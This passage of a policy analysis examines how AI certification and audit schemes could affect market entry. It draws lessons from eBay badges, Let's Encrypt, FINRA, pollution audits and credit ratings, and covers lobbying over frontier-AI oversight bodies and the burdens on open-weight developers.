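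*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, about 5%. The compliance rate could be higher than 5%, because the law covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer broke the law or wasn't subject to it.

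Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 possible problems. A first violation carries a fine of up to $500.

Too few audits have been published under Local Law 144 to tell how an enforced audit rule would affect entry, but the law's treatment of new products is a useful model. An employer that has never used a program can rely on an audit that the seller arranged with data from other customers. If the seller has no customers yet, the auditor can use test data. One audit can therefore serve many buyers, and a new product can pass without a history of use.

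### A stricter badge on eBay

eBay's badge costs nothing to apply for, and sellers can trade without it. In September 2009 the company replaced its old badge, "Powerseller", with a more demanding one, "Top Rated Seller". To earn the new badge, a seller needed at least 100 sales worth at least $3,000 in total over the previous year, along with very few poor ratings or complaints. Badged sellers got a 20% discount on eBay's commission and a higher place in search results.

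Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2018) found in *Certification, Reputation and Entry* that making seller badges harder to earn increased entry at first. They compared 400 product categories, because the same rule took badges away from more sellers in some categories than in others. Where the share of badged sellers fell by 10% more, entry rose by 3% more over the first three to six months. After seven to twelve months, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

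A stricter badge can attract newcomers. Suppose, for example, that equal numbers of low-, middle- and high-quality sellers offer goods worth 30, 60 and 90. Buyers can see only whether a seller has a badge, so they pay each seller the average value of the goods in its group, badged or unbadged.

| Seller's quality | Price when middle and high sellers have the badge | Price when only high sellers have it |
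|---|---|---|
| Low (30) | 30 | 45 |
| Middle (60) | 75 | 45 |
| High (90) | 75 | 90 |

The best sellers gain because the badge now sets them apart. The worst gain too, because they share the unbadged group with decent sellers who have just lost their badges. Only the middle group loses. A seller in that group would benefit from raising its quality to 90 to regain the badge if doing so cost less than 45 per sale.

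The eBay data fit this pattern well. A larger share of new sellers came from the top and bottom fifths of the quality range, and new sellers' average quality rose and stayed higher. Established sellers who lost the badge had to accept lower prices relative to others. The only established sellers who clearly improved their service were those who lost the badge and won it back within three months.

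The mechanism would disappear if eBay banned sellers without a badge, because newcomers could never make the 100 sales needed to earn one. Even in a voluntary scheme, some of the extra entrants are the worst sellers. That is tolerable for second-hand clothes but not for AI models that could help with an attack.

Certification can also rely less on a company's track record. In *From High Bar to Uneven Bars*, Hui, Liu and Zhang (2023) studied an experiment in which a large online marketplace added a badge that was easier to earn than its top one and relied less on the seller's history. The American Marketing Association's *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do* (2026) reports that eBay later based its badge more on things sellers control directly, such as shipping on time, and that sellers improved on those measures. A new seller can ship on time from its first day but needs months to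 collect good reviews. Similarly, a start-up could pass a test of its model long before it could show an auditor three years of clean incident records.

### Free certificates for websites

A web browser treats a site as secure only if the site has a certificate from an issuer it trusts. Before December 2015, most site owners who wanted a certificate paid a commercial issuer, installed it by hand and had to remember to renew it. That month, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service backed by Mozilla, Cisco and others, began issuing certificates free and automatically.

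A program on the site owner's server asks Let's Encrypt for a certificate. Let's Encrypt replies with a random code, which the program places at a particular address on the site. If Let's Encrypt finds the code there, which shows that the applicant controls the site, it issues a certificate that lasts 90 days. The program repeats the process before the certificate expires.

Let's Encrypt also needed browsers to trust it. New issuers usually wait years for old phones and computers to add them to their lists of trusted issuers, and during such a wait Let's Encrypt's free certificates would have been of little use. It avoided the delay because IdenTrust, an established competitor, vouched for it with its own signature, so most browsers accepted the new certificates at once.

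Let's Encrypt had issued free certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019 (Aas et al., *Let's Encrypt*, 2019). The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% at Let's Encrypt's launch to roughly 80% in 2020. Free certificates contributed to this rise, as did Google, which had started to favour encrypted sites in search results and to label others "not secure" in Chrome. Google's measures put pressure on small sites to encrypt, and free certificates gave them an easy way to do so.

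The service cost less than three cents per site to run in 2019, based on its budget of $3.6 million and the roughly 150 million sites it served at the start of that year. Sponsors covered the fixed cost, which site owners would otherwise have shared through the price they paid.

Certificate issuers, by contrast, became more concentrated. By 2019 Let's Encrypt had more valid certificates in use than all its competitors combined. A share of just over 50% contributes more than 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, enough on its own to make a market highly concentrated. This did not raise prices for site owners, because Let's Encrypt's certificates were free and other companies offered free ones too. The danger was that one issuer's failure could affect many sites at once. In 2020 a software bug forced Let's Encrypt to schedule about three million certificates for cancellation within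 days, but it left more than a million in place because cancelling them would have disrupted too many sites.

The certificate is cheap because it proves only that its holder controls a site. It doesn't show that the holder is honest, and a fraudster can get one as easily as a bank can. Attested tests of AI models could also be cheap to repeat, but they are similarly narrow.

### When customers, insurers and courts want a certificate

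No American law requires cloud companies in general to have a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's account of how a company protects its customers' data. Rieben (2026), in *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026*, describes how buyers came to require one. Around 2010, customers relied on questionnaires that suppliers filled in themselves. Some large buyers then began requiring an independent report, others followed, and within a few years a supplier could hardly sell to a big company without one. Rieben expects the same to happen with AI and recommends that buyers ask for an ISO 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report that covers AI. Rieben is a partner in a firm that sells both kinds of audit, but the history of SOC 2 makes the prediction plausible.

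Suppose a certificate costs $60,000 a year, and a start-up has 20 possible customers who would each bring in $10,000 of profit. If three of them insist on the certificate, it is worth $30,000 and the start-up can do without it. If seven insist, it is worth $70,000, so the start-up buys it. If all 20 insist, the start-up keeps $140,000 of its $200,000 profit. But a company with only five possible customers, all of whom insist, would earn $50,000 from them, less than the certificate costs, and would have to leave the market. Because the requirement comes from customers rather than legislation, no statutory size threshold protects the smaller company.

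Companies that already have certificates can add another cheaply. According to Rieben, an auditor can often include AI in a SOC 2 examination that a company is having anyway, so the extra cost is lower than many expect. A new company has to pay for the whole examination.

Insurers can create similar pressure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched in 2025, has written a standard for AI agents and combines certification with insurance. If a hospital buys only from insured suppliers and insurers cover only certified ones, suppliers need the certificate to sell to the hospital, even if the hospital doesn't ask for it. This arrangement could help an unknown company, because the hospital can rely on the insurer to pay for losses instead of relying on the company's reputation.

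The legal protection a certificate offers is likely to appeal more to large companies. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 gives companies a defence in some cases if they substantially follow a recognised framework for managing AI risk, and a certificate would be useful evidence that they do. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of losing a lawsuit for $50 million, and a certificate halves that chance. If the company can pay the full amount, the certificate saves it an average of $500,000 a year. A company with only $5 million can't lose more than that, so the certificate saves it an average of $50,000 a year, and it wouldn't pay $60,000 a year for one.

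### Which features went with more entry

| Scheme | Can a firm sell without it? | Typical cost | Typical wait | Evidence on entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA Class III | No | About $75 million | Often about two years | Entry rose when the FDA moved devices to Class II |
| EU medical devices | No, above the lowest risk class | Hundreds of thousands of euros | 13–24 months | Firms report fewer first launches |
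| FedRAMP | Generally not to federal agencies | Tens of thousands to millions of dollars | Over a year, less since 2025 | More approvals after a queue cleared |
| CMMC level 2 | Not on the contracts it covers | $105,000 over three years for a small firm, plus security work | Depends on assessors | Too early |
| eBay badge | Yes | No fee | At least 100 sales | Entry rose for a few months |
| Let's Encrypt | Yes, with browser warnings | Free | Minutes | Very wide adoption |

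Only the FDA and eBay studies come close to showing cause and effect, because both compare markets where the rules changed with markets where they changed less or not at all. The other evidence is correlational at best. Let's Encrypt grew while browsers were pushing sites to encrypt, and European device makers changed their launch plans during a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic, so both changes may have had other causes.

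Lower prices and shorter waits accompanied more entry in every case with usable figures. The FDA study is the most convincing, but it can't separate the effects of price and waiting time because moving to a lower class cut both. FedRAMP's experience in 2025 suggests that waiting time matters even when the test stays the same. However, an approval doesn't necessarily add a new competitor, since many of the companies in that queue may have been selling cloud services elsewhere for years.

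Shortages of certifiers caused the most trouble where a government imposed a new requirement on thousands of firms at once. The EU had to delay its deadlines, and the CMMC figures suggest a similar risk. eBay and Let's Encrypt never had a queue because software does the checking. Public schemes can also automate, as FedRAMP 20x shows, but only for requirements that software can measure.

When one authority accepts another's check, firms avoid paying for it twice. Several countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, use a shared audit of medical device makers' quality systems. The EU is only an observer of that programme, but 13 EU certifiers also carry out its audits, and they have combined the shared audit with the EU one for more than 1,600 European certificates. FedRAMP lets one US agency reuse another's approval of a cloud service. There is no good evidence on how either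 arrangement has affected entry, though the saving should be largest for a small firm that wants to sell to several countries or agencies.

An unknown company benefits most from a certificate that buyers already trust and that it can earn before it has customers. A new website can get the same basic certificate as a famous one within minutes. A new eBay seller can't get the badge in its first weeks, and under the older FedRAMP rules a start-up needed a customer before it could apply. FDA approval doesn't require existing customers, but only a company with a great deal of money can obtain it.

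Qualified AI auditors are scarce. *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) warns that competition for them could make audits slower and more expensive, and that organisations rushing to train more might lower their standards. The Illinois rule covers too few developers to strain this supply much by itself. A shortage is more likely if banks, hospitals and government departments start asking thousands of AI companies for certificates at about the same time. Auditors would then have good reason to serve their largest regular clients first, and a start-up could lose a contract while waiting for an audit.

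## Can the largest developers shape the rules and the auditors?

Large developers can influence both what the rules require and how strictly auditors apply them. A biased standard shuts out rivals whose models are just as safe. Lenient auditing endangers the public by passing models that should have failed, but it doesn't by itself keep anyone out of the market. The evidence for leniency is strong, because auditors in other industries have often given favorable reports to the companies paying them. There is much less evidence that leading AI developers have used rules against their rivals, and the largest companies disagree about which rules they want.

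### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule brings five companies $20 million a year each and costs 100 million customers $1.50 a year each. Customers lose $50 million a year more than the companies gain, but each company has good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly any customer would spend time fighting over $1.50.

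Stigler thought any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. But he also noticed that politics can favour small firms, because politicians care about the number of firms as well as their sales. When the US government limited oil imports, it gave small refineries larger quotas, relative to their size, than it gave big ones. The revenue thresholds in American AI laws look more like those quotas than the airline entry controls.

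Bruce Yandle, formerly of the US Federal Trade Commission, described in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules win public support. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans closed legal shops, and they didn't need to argue for the bans in public because the Baptists already did.

In AI, researchers who fear a catastrophe might be the Baptists and leading developers the bootleggers, though one company or even one person can have both motives. A rule with both kinds of support can still be good, as a Sunday ban on alcohol sales might well reduce drunkenness. Yandle's account is a reason to examine the rule's form, because sincere supporters may accept a version that restricts newcomers more than safety requires.

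### Who backed which rules

If leading developers saw compulsory checks as protection from competition, they should have supported the strictest proposals. Most did not.

| Proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024), with yearly outside audits | Elon Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta and start-up investors |
| California SB 53 (2025), without audits in its final form | Anthropic | Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce |
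| White House order on voluntary vetting (May 2026) | OpenAI and Anthropic | David Sacks and, in some accounts, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg |
| Federally supervised testing body (July to September 2026) | Google DeepMind and Microsoft | Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to press reports |

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, is the best test of Stigler's theory because it would have required audits and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI and Google opposed it anyway. Anthropic asked for a narrower bill, then told Newsom that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Start-up investors such as Andreessen Horowitz objected on behalf of small companies, although hardly any small company could afford to train such a model.

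In June 2026 a frontier developer published a plan for Congress to adopt the California, New York and Illinois rules nationally and then override state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois audit bill was still pending at the time. A company might accept a yearly audit in exchange for a single set of rules, so that it no longer has to negotiate with fifty legislatures. That motive has little to do with excluding rivals, and a smaller developer that sells nationwide might want the same bargain.

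The federal fights divided the largest companies. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that the May order would have created some oversight of powerful new models but no licensing system. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the order's voluntary vetting, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). President Trump then decided not to sign the order.

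Two months later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it thoughtful. Hassabis wanted developers to submit models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and compulsory once the tests had proved reliable.

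By then all three leading developers had asked for outside testing in some form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their plans: Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases, Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body, and Altman wanted an international forum that would certify countries and companies. Axios points out that these companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complex certification process, which start-ups and open developers would find much harder.

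Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang reportedly made a similar argument to Trump in separate conversations, telling him that Hassabis's body would cement the dominance of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Duprey, 2026, *Gang of 3*). Zuckerberg had objected more mildly earlier, in August. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) reports that Trump called him, and that Zuckerberg asked for appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach but did not ask him to scrap the plan.

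These critics are large companies themselves, and their warning about entrenchment suits their businesses, though it may be right. Meta had revenue of $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and it could lose if companies with stronger models wrote the tests. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every developer, so it gains from a market with many buyers and loses from anything that slows their spending.

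Zuckerberg soon helped shape the alternative, a voluntary industry pledge. He began thinking about the idea at a state dinner, and the White House announced the pledge the following week, Gold (2026) reports in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*. At the meeting on 29 September, Trump stressed self-regulation over government rules, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). Large companies therefore helped shape both the proposed oversight and the voluntary pledge.

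### What a lobbying position can prove

A leader's support for a rule is weak evidence that the rule would entrench it, because a leader may support harmless rules too. It may believe in them, want a predictable national standard, or hope to prevent something stricter. Suppose an observer thinks a rule is equally likely to entrench the leaders or not. If a leader would support 80% of entrenching rules and 60% of the others, then

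probability that the rule entrenches, given the leader's support = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

The leader's support moves the estimate by only seven points. Opposition is just as hard to interpret, because companies often oppose what a rule might become. Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, worried that the voluntary review in the May order might later become compulsory, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complains that people kept opposing a bill as a threat to open models, though he read it as restricting only closed developers.

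The facts about private lobbying can be uncertain. The Standard describes one account in which Sacks made the decisive call alone and another in which Musk and Zuckerberg also called. Musk says the second account is false. He praised Hassabis's framework in July, two months before reports that he had argued against it.

Political spending is a better guide to how much companies care about the rules than their statements, which cost them nothing. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million that opposed many state AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026. This spending shows that both sides thought the rules mattered a great deal, but not whether either side expected them to exclude competitors.

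The changes that companies obtain in a bill help show whether they want to burden their rivals. Opponents of SB 53 got its audit requirement removed, which reduced the leading developers' obligations, and its revenue threshold raised, which exempted mid-sized companies from the heavier duties. An established company trying to burden its rivals would have wanted a lower threshold. Industry pressure made this law weaker and narrower, which is more a reason to worry about safety than about competition.

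*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) gives a reason companies might promote their own safety work while resisting legislation. It argues that model evaluations and alignment research can direct regulators' attention towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The argument fits the September pledge quite well but fits Amodei's proposal badly, since a government that could block a release would have more control over Anthropic than it has now.

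Share prices could provide better evidence if more AI developers were publicly traded. If surprise news of a rule raised a leader's share price by 2% and lowered its smaller rivals' by 3%, while the rest of the market stayed flat, that would suggest investors expected the rule to shift profits towards the leader. Researchers can't yet run this test properly because most small developers are private.

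### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

After the federal plan stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began setting up a similar body themselves, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the collaboration on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

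Accounts of why the federal plan failed differ slightly. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) says a draft executive order lacked support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by the Chinese business journalist 李, puts more weight on opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, and adds that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Lobbying against a body that might favour the three leaders may therefore have left them running their own body with less supervision.

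SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and decide who qualifies as an auditor. The founders have not settled whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government's own testing centre. Its standards would be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Stan notes that its enforcement powers are undefined.

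Membership is also undecided. 李 reports that the founders don't expect to assess Meta or many open-model developers in the first round, but that SAFA would decide which models count as frontier and could include theirs later. The exemption spares these developers the early cost, but it could also leave them without a vote while the leading developers write standards that will apply to them in 2028 or 2029. Some people in the industry told The Information that SAFA might become a barrier to entry for this reason.

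Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and says the dispute is over "who writes them, who gets to participate". Cohere competes with the three founders, so it has a stake in the dispute, but it is much more like the companies that entrenchment would hurt than Meta or Nvidia are.

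Hassabis's original design protected better against this problem. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a board with a majority of independent members and seats for open-source representatives. The government would also have supervised the body. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, which proposes a similar body, responds to critics that companies already shape AI policy through opaque lobbying, and that a supervised body would replace some of that lobbying with a formal public process. This is a reasonable defence of a body whose rules the government must approve, but it doesn't apply to SAFA as reported, because nobody outside the industry would have to approve anything.

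The reported candidates for SAFA's leadership include former senior officials from both parties, such as Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although the founders had not approached everyone on the list. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Barnes advised the body that decides who may audit those companies, other would-be auditors might reasonably ask that she recuse herself from those decisions.

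SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. Even as a voluntary body, it could become powerful if a state, or banks and insurers, accepted only auditors it had approved. If SAFA required auditors to have worked on three frontier models, for example, only organisations that the leading developers had already let work on their models would qualify, and a start-up would have to hire one of those organisations.

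### How competitors can bend a standard

A dispute over electrical wiring shows how a safety standard can exclude a good product. Many American states and cities turn the National Fire Protection Association's electrical code into law. In 1980 the association considered whether to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Steel companies paid for 230 people to join the association and vote. The proposal to allow plastic lost by 394 votes to 390.

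A plastic conduit maker sued Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Allied in 1988. Competition law can therefore punish this behaviour, but an AI start-up that had to wait eight years for such a ruling would have missed many generations of models.

Mueller and Yoo (2026), two legal scholars, defend private standards as the best practical way to govern AI if the standards come from open processes with many kinds of participants. The conduit case suggests that openness needs further protection, because the steel companies won by using the association's open membership. Limiting each interest group's votes would have stopped them, as would a rule that specified how well conduit must resist fire and let the maker choose the material.

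The same choice arises in AI standards. A rule that every developer must employ a 20-person safety team would take half the staff of a 40-person start-up, but only a small fraction of the staff at a company with thousands of employees. A rule that a model must not help with certain cyberattacks would apply equally to both. Some safety practices, such as responding to incidents at night, need people, so a standard can't consist entirely of tests, but it should give a reason for each staffing rule.

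### FINRA and small brokers

FINRA's record partly supports both worries about SAFA, though less than critics of either kind suggest. Its membership fell by roughly a third, from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to about 3,300 in 2023, and most of the firms that disappeared were small. But the same period included the financial crisis, falling commissions and a move towards investment advice, which FINRA doesn't regulate. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many firms left because of FINRA's rules.

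Small firms elect three members of FINRA's board, the same number as large firms, and members from outside the industry outnumber industry members. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* of "composition drift", in which these outside members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Even so, these seats offer small brokers more protection than anything SAFA's founders have announced for small developers.

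The stronger complaint is that FINRA is too gentle with large firms. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who says that some big brokerages find occasional multimillion-dollar fines cheaper than full compliance. Suppose a large broker can save $3 million a year by skimping on controls and expects a $5 million fine every five years. After fines, it still saves an average of $2 million a year. One such fine would bankrupt a small broker with $4 million in capital, so the small broker has to comply. A fine that is low for a large firm can therefore give it an advantage over smaller competitors, even if the regulator treats everyone alike.

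FINRA has been slow to act against risky small firms too. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so its clients may benefit from such findings. But the example suggests that FINRA is lenient in general as well as favouring big firms.

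### When a company chooses its own auditor

Most proposals for AI audits let developers choose and pay the auditor. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw in schemes based on independent verification organizations (IVOs), including the FRONTIER Act. It also describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help companies in court. A developer that can choose among five certifiers has reason to look for the most lenient one.

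An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies can't choose their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to have their pollution audited. Each plant normally hired its own auditor. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors more for accurate reports.

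Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by polluting less, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

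Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. But the experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without repeat measurements.

The result only partly applies to AI. An engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument and get a similar number, but two competent AI auditors may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. This gives auditors more room to favour the developer and makes favouritism harder to detect. On the other hand, a well-known developer has more to lose than a textile plant in Gujarat if a false report is exposed.

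### More competition, worse ratings

Credit ratings suggest that competition among auditors can lower the quality of their work, rather than raise it, when the company being assessed pays. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied American corporate ratings as Fitch grew into a serious competitor to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries where Fitch gained more business, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default.

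One explanation is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose a lenient opinion wins an auditor a $3 million contract but carries a 20% risk of a scandal that destroys its business. If the business is worth $50 million, the expected loss is $10 million and the auditor stays honest. If new rivals have reduced the value of the business to $10 million, the expected loss is only $2 million and the auditor can expect to profit from being lenient.

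Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) later disputed this finding, arguing that Fitch gained business in industries that differed in other ways, and that these differences explained the higher ratings. Competition has raised standards in other cases. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that when Standard & Poor's entered the insurance ratings market, which another agency had dominated, it set a higher standard than that agency for a similar grade. Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began covering the same companies.

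Who pays the new auditor may therefore matter more than how many auditors there are. Licensing more certifiers might keep fees down, but certifiers chosen by developers could compete on leniency as well as price. They would have a better reason to compete on accuracy if customers or insurers chose them.

### Few auditors and very large clients

In frontier AI, an auditor could depend heavily on a single client. If an auditor has five large developers paying $5 million each and a start-up paying $300,000, losing one of the large developers would cut its revenue by about 20%, while losing the start-up would cut it by about 1%. The auditor has a reason to give the large developers the benefit of the doubt, and it can show its independence by being strict with the start-up, at little risk to its revenue.

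Ratings of mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis seem to have worked this way. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared similarly rated securities from large and small issuers. Investors demanded higher yields on the large issuers' securities during the boom of 2004 to 2006, and those securities later lost more value. The rating agencies had apparently been more lenient with their biggest clients. Such leniency can become a competition problem because, if a market leader can get the same certificate more easily, buyers who trust it will favour the leader's riskier product.

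The most intensive checks on AI developers so far depend more on access than on fees. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like that of its own employees, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

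These assessors can see far more than an outside tester, and their freedom to publish makes a cover-up difficult. But the developer still decides which assessors get access. An assessor that charges no fee, as METR charged none for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, could still lose the access it needs. Nguyen and colleagues note that without guaranteed access, an independent overseer can evaluate only what a company allows it to see.

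Bank supervision also shows that examiners who work inside a company can become too close to it. A 2009 review led by Columbia professor David Beim found that the New York Federal Reserve's supervisors had often been too deferential to the banks they examined. Regularly rotating examiners between companies reduces that risk, but a newcomer needs months to learn a developer's systems.

Embedded assessment would be hard to extend to every developer. Placing six assessors at each of eight companies would require 48 people, plus replacements for those who rotate out. If the leading developers take most of the qualified people, a challenger may get a less thorough report from less experienced auditors, even if it would welcome closer inspection.

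### Ways to loosen the tie

Assigning auditors at random has the best direct evidence, from Gujarat. It would also stop auditors from serving their larger clients first. The main objection is the shortage of auditors. If only four are qualified and two have recently advised the developer, the draw is between the other two. An assigned auditor may also know little about the system, and the developer would have to show its most valuable secrets to an organisation it did not choose.

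Random assignment also faces resistance from those it would affect. After the financial crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law, passed in 2010, only asked the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC did not adopt it.

**Pooled fees** cut the link between one audit and one payment, but auditors still depend on the industry for money. If three developers voluntarily provide $90 million of a testing body's $100 million budget in equal shares, each can threaten to withdraw 30% of the budget. A compulsory levy would end that threat. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and use only money from outside the industry to write standards, leaving companies to fund shared testing tools. That division makes sense, since a biased standard affects every developer that follows it. But outside money is hard to find, because government budgets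 change and many philanthropists in AI safety have ties to the laboratories.

Public auditors don't need a developer's repeat business, but they can lose their independence to politicians. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he once worked for Anthropic. A rule against hiring from the laboratories avoids one conflict of interest, but it also excludes many of the people who know how to test the models. Government salaries make the shortage of qualified candidates worse.

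**An overseer of auditors** lets developers keep choosing their auditors but punishes auditors who do bad work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created one for accountants, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and is funded by a compulsory levy. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for listed companies between 2001 and 2008, and that they had generally done poorer work than those that stayed. AI has far too few auditors to lose many, so an AI overseer might have to begin by training weak auditors and expel them only for serious failures.

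Auditors can also try to influence their overseer. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly through staff it had hired from the board. In 2019 it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for this and for its employees' cheating on internal exams. Surprise inspections and limits on moving between the overseer and the audited companies would be especially important in a field where a few dozen people do most of the work.

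AI Frontiers proposes **compulsory insurance** as an alternative to auditors paid by developers. An insurer that misjudged a model would have to pay for the damage, so it would have a financial reason to inspect the model accurately. It could also charge a careful small developer a lower premium than a careless large one, an advantage that an ordinary audit certificate doesn't provide.

The premium could still be a heavy fixed cost. If a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage, the average annual loss is $2 million, and an insurer might charge $4 million to cover its costs and uncertainty. That is 8% of revenue for a company with $50 million in sales and 0.008% for one with $50 billion. Charging both companies the same premium may be fair if their models are equally dangerous, but it would favour the larger one. An insurer also loses nothing more once damage exceeds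 the policy limit, so with a $2 billion limit it has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one. There have also been too few AI disasters to price either with confidence.

American nuclear operators carry private insurance against large, rare losses and contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. A similar pool for AI developers would spread the risk and give each member a reason to care about the others' safety. The largest members could also use the pool to keep out competitors, unless the law required it to accept any developer that met published safety conditions.

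## What happens to open-weight developers?

The verification laws now in force are manageable for most open-weight developers. American states exempt nearly all small ones, and the EU exempts many open models from part of the paperwork. A compulsory safety test before release would burden them much more, because anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, while a closed model can pass with the help of filters that its developer controls.

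### What a developer gives up on release day

A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer, correct a fault for every user at once and charge for each answer. It can do none of this for copies that other people run. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace.

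The lost income can matter even if the developer is large. Suppose verification costs $1 million a year. A closed model that makes a $10 million profit still earns $9 million after verification. An equally good open model might make a profit of only $600,000 from hosting, because other companies can host it too, so it would lose $400,000 after verification. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud, as Xu and colleagues note, but few developers own a cloud. Revenue thresholds don't fully solve the problem, because they count everything a company sells. Amazon's shop and cloud sales put it far above $500 million even if Ergo earns nothing.

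The developer also can't vouch for what others make from its model. Hugging Face has counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to Xu and colleagues. Even a $100 automated test of each would cost $15 million, and Alibaba has no contract with most of the people who made them.

### Duties that assume the developer is in control

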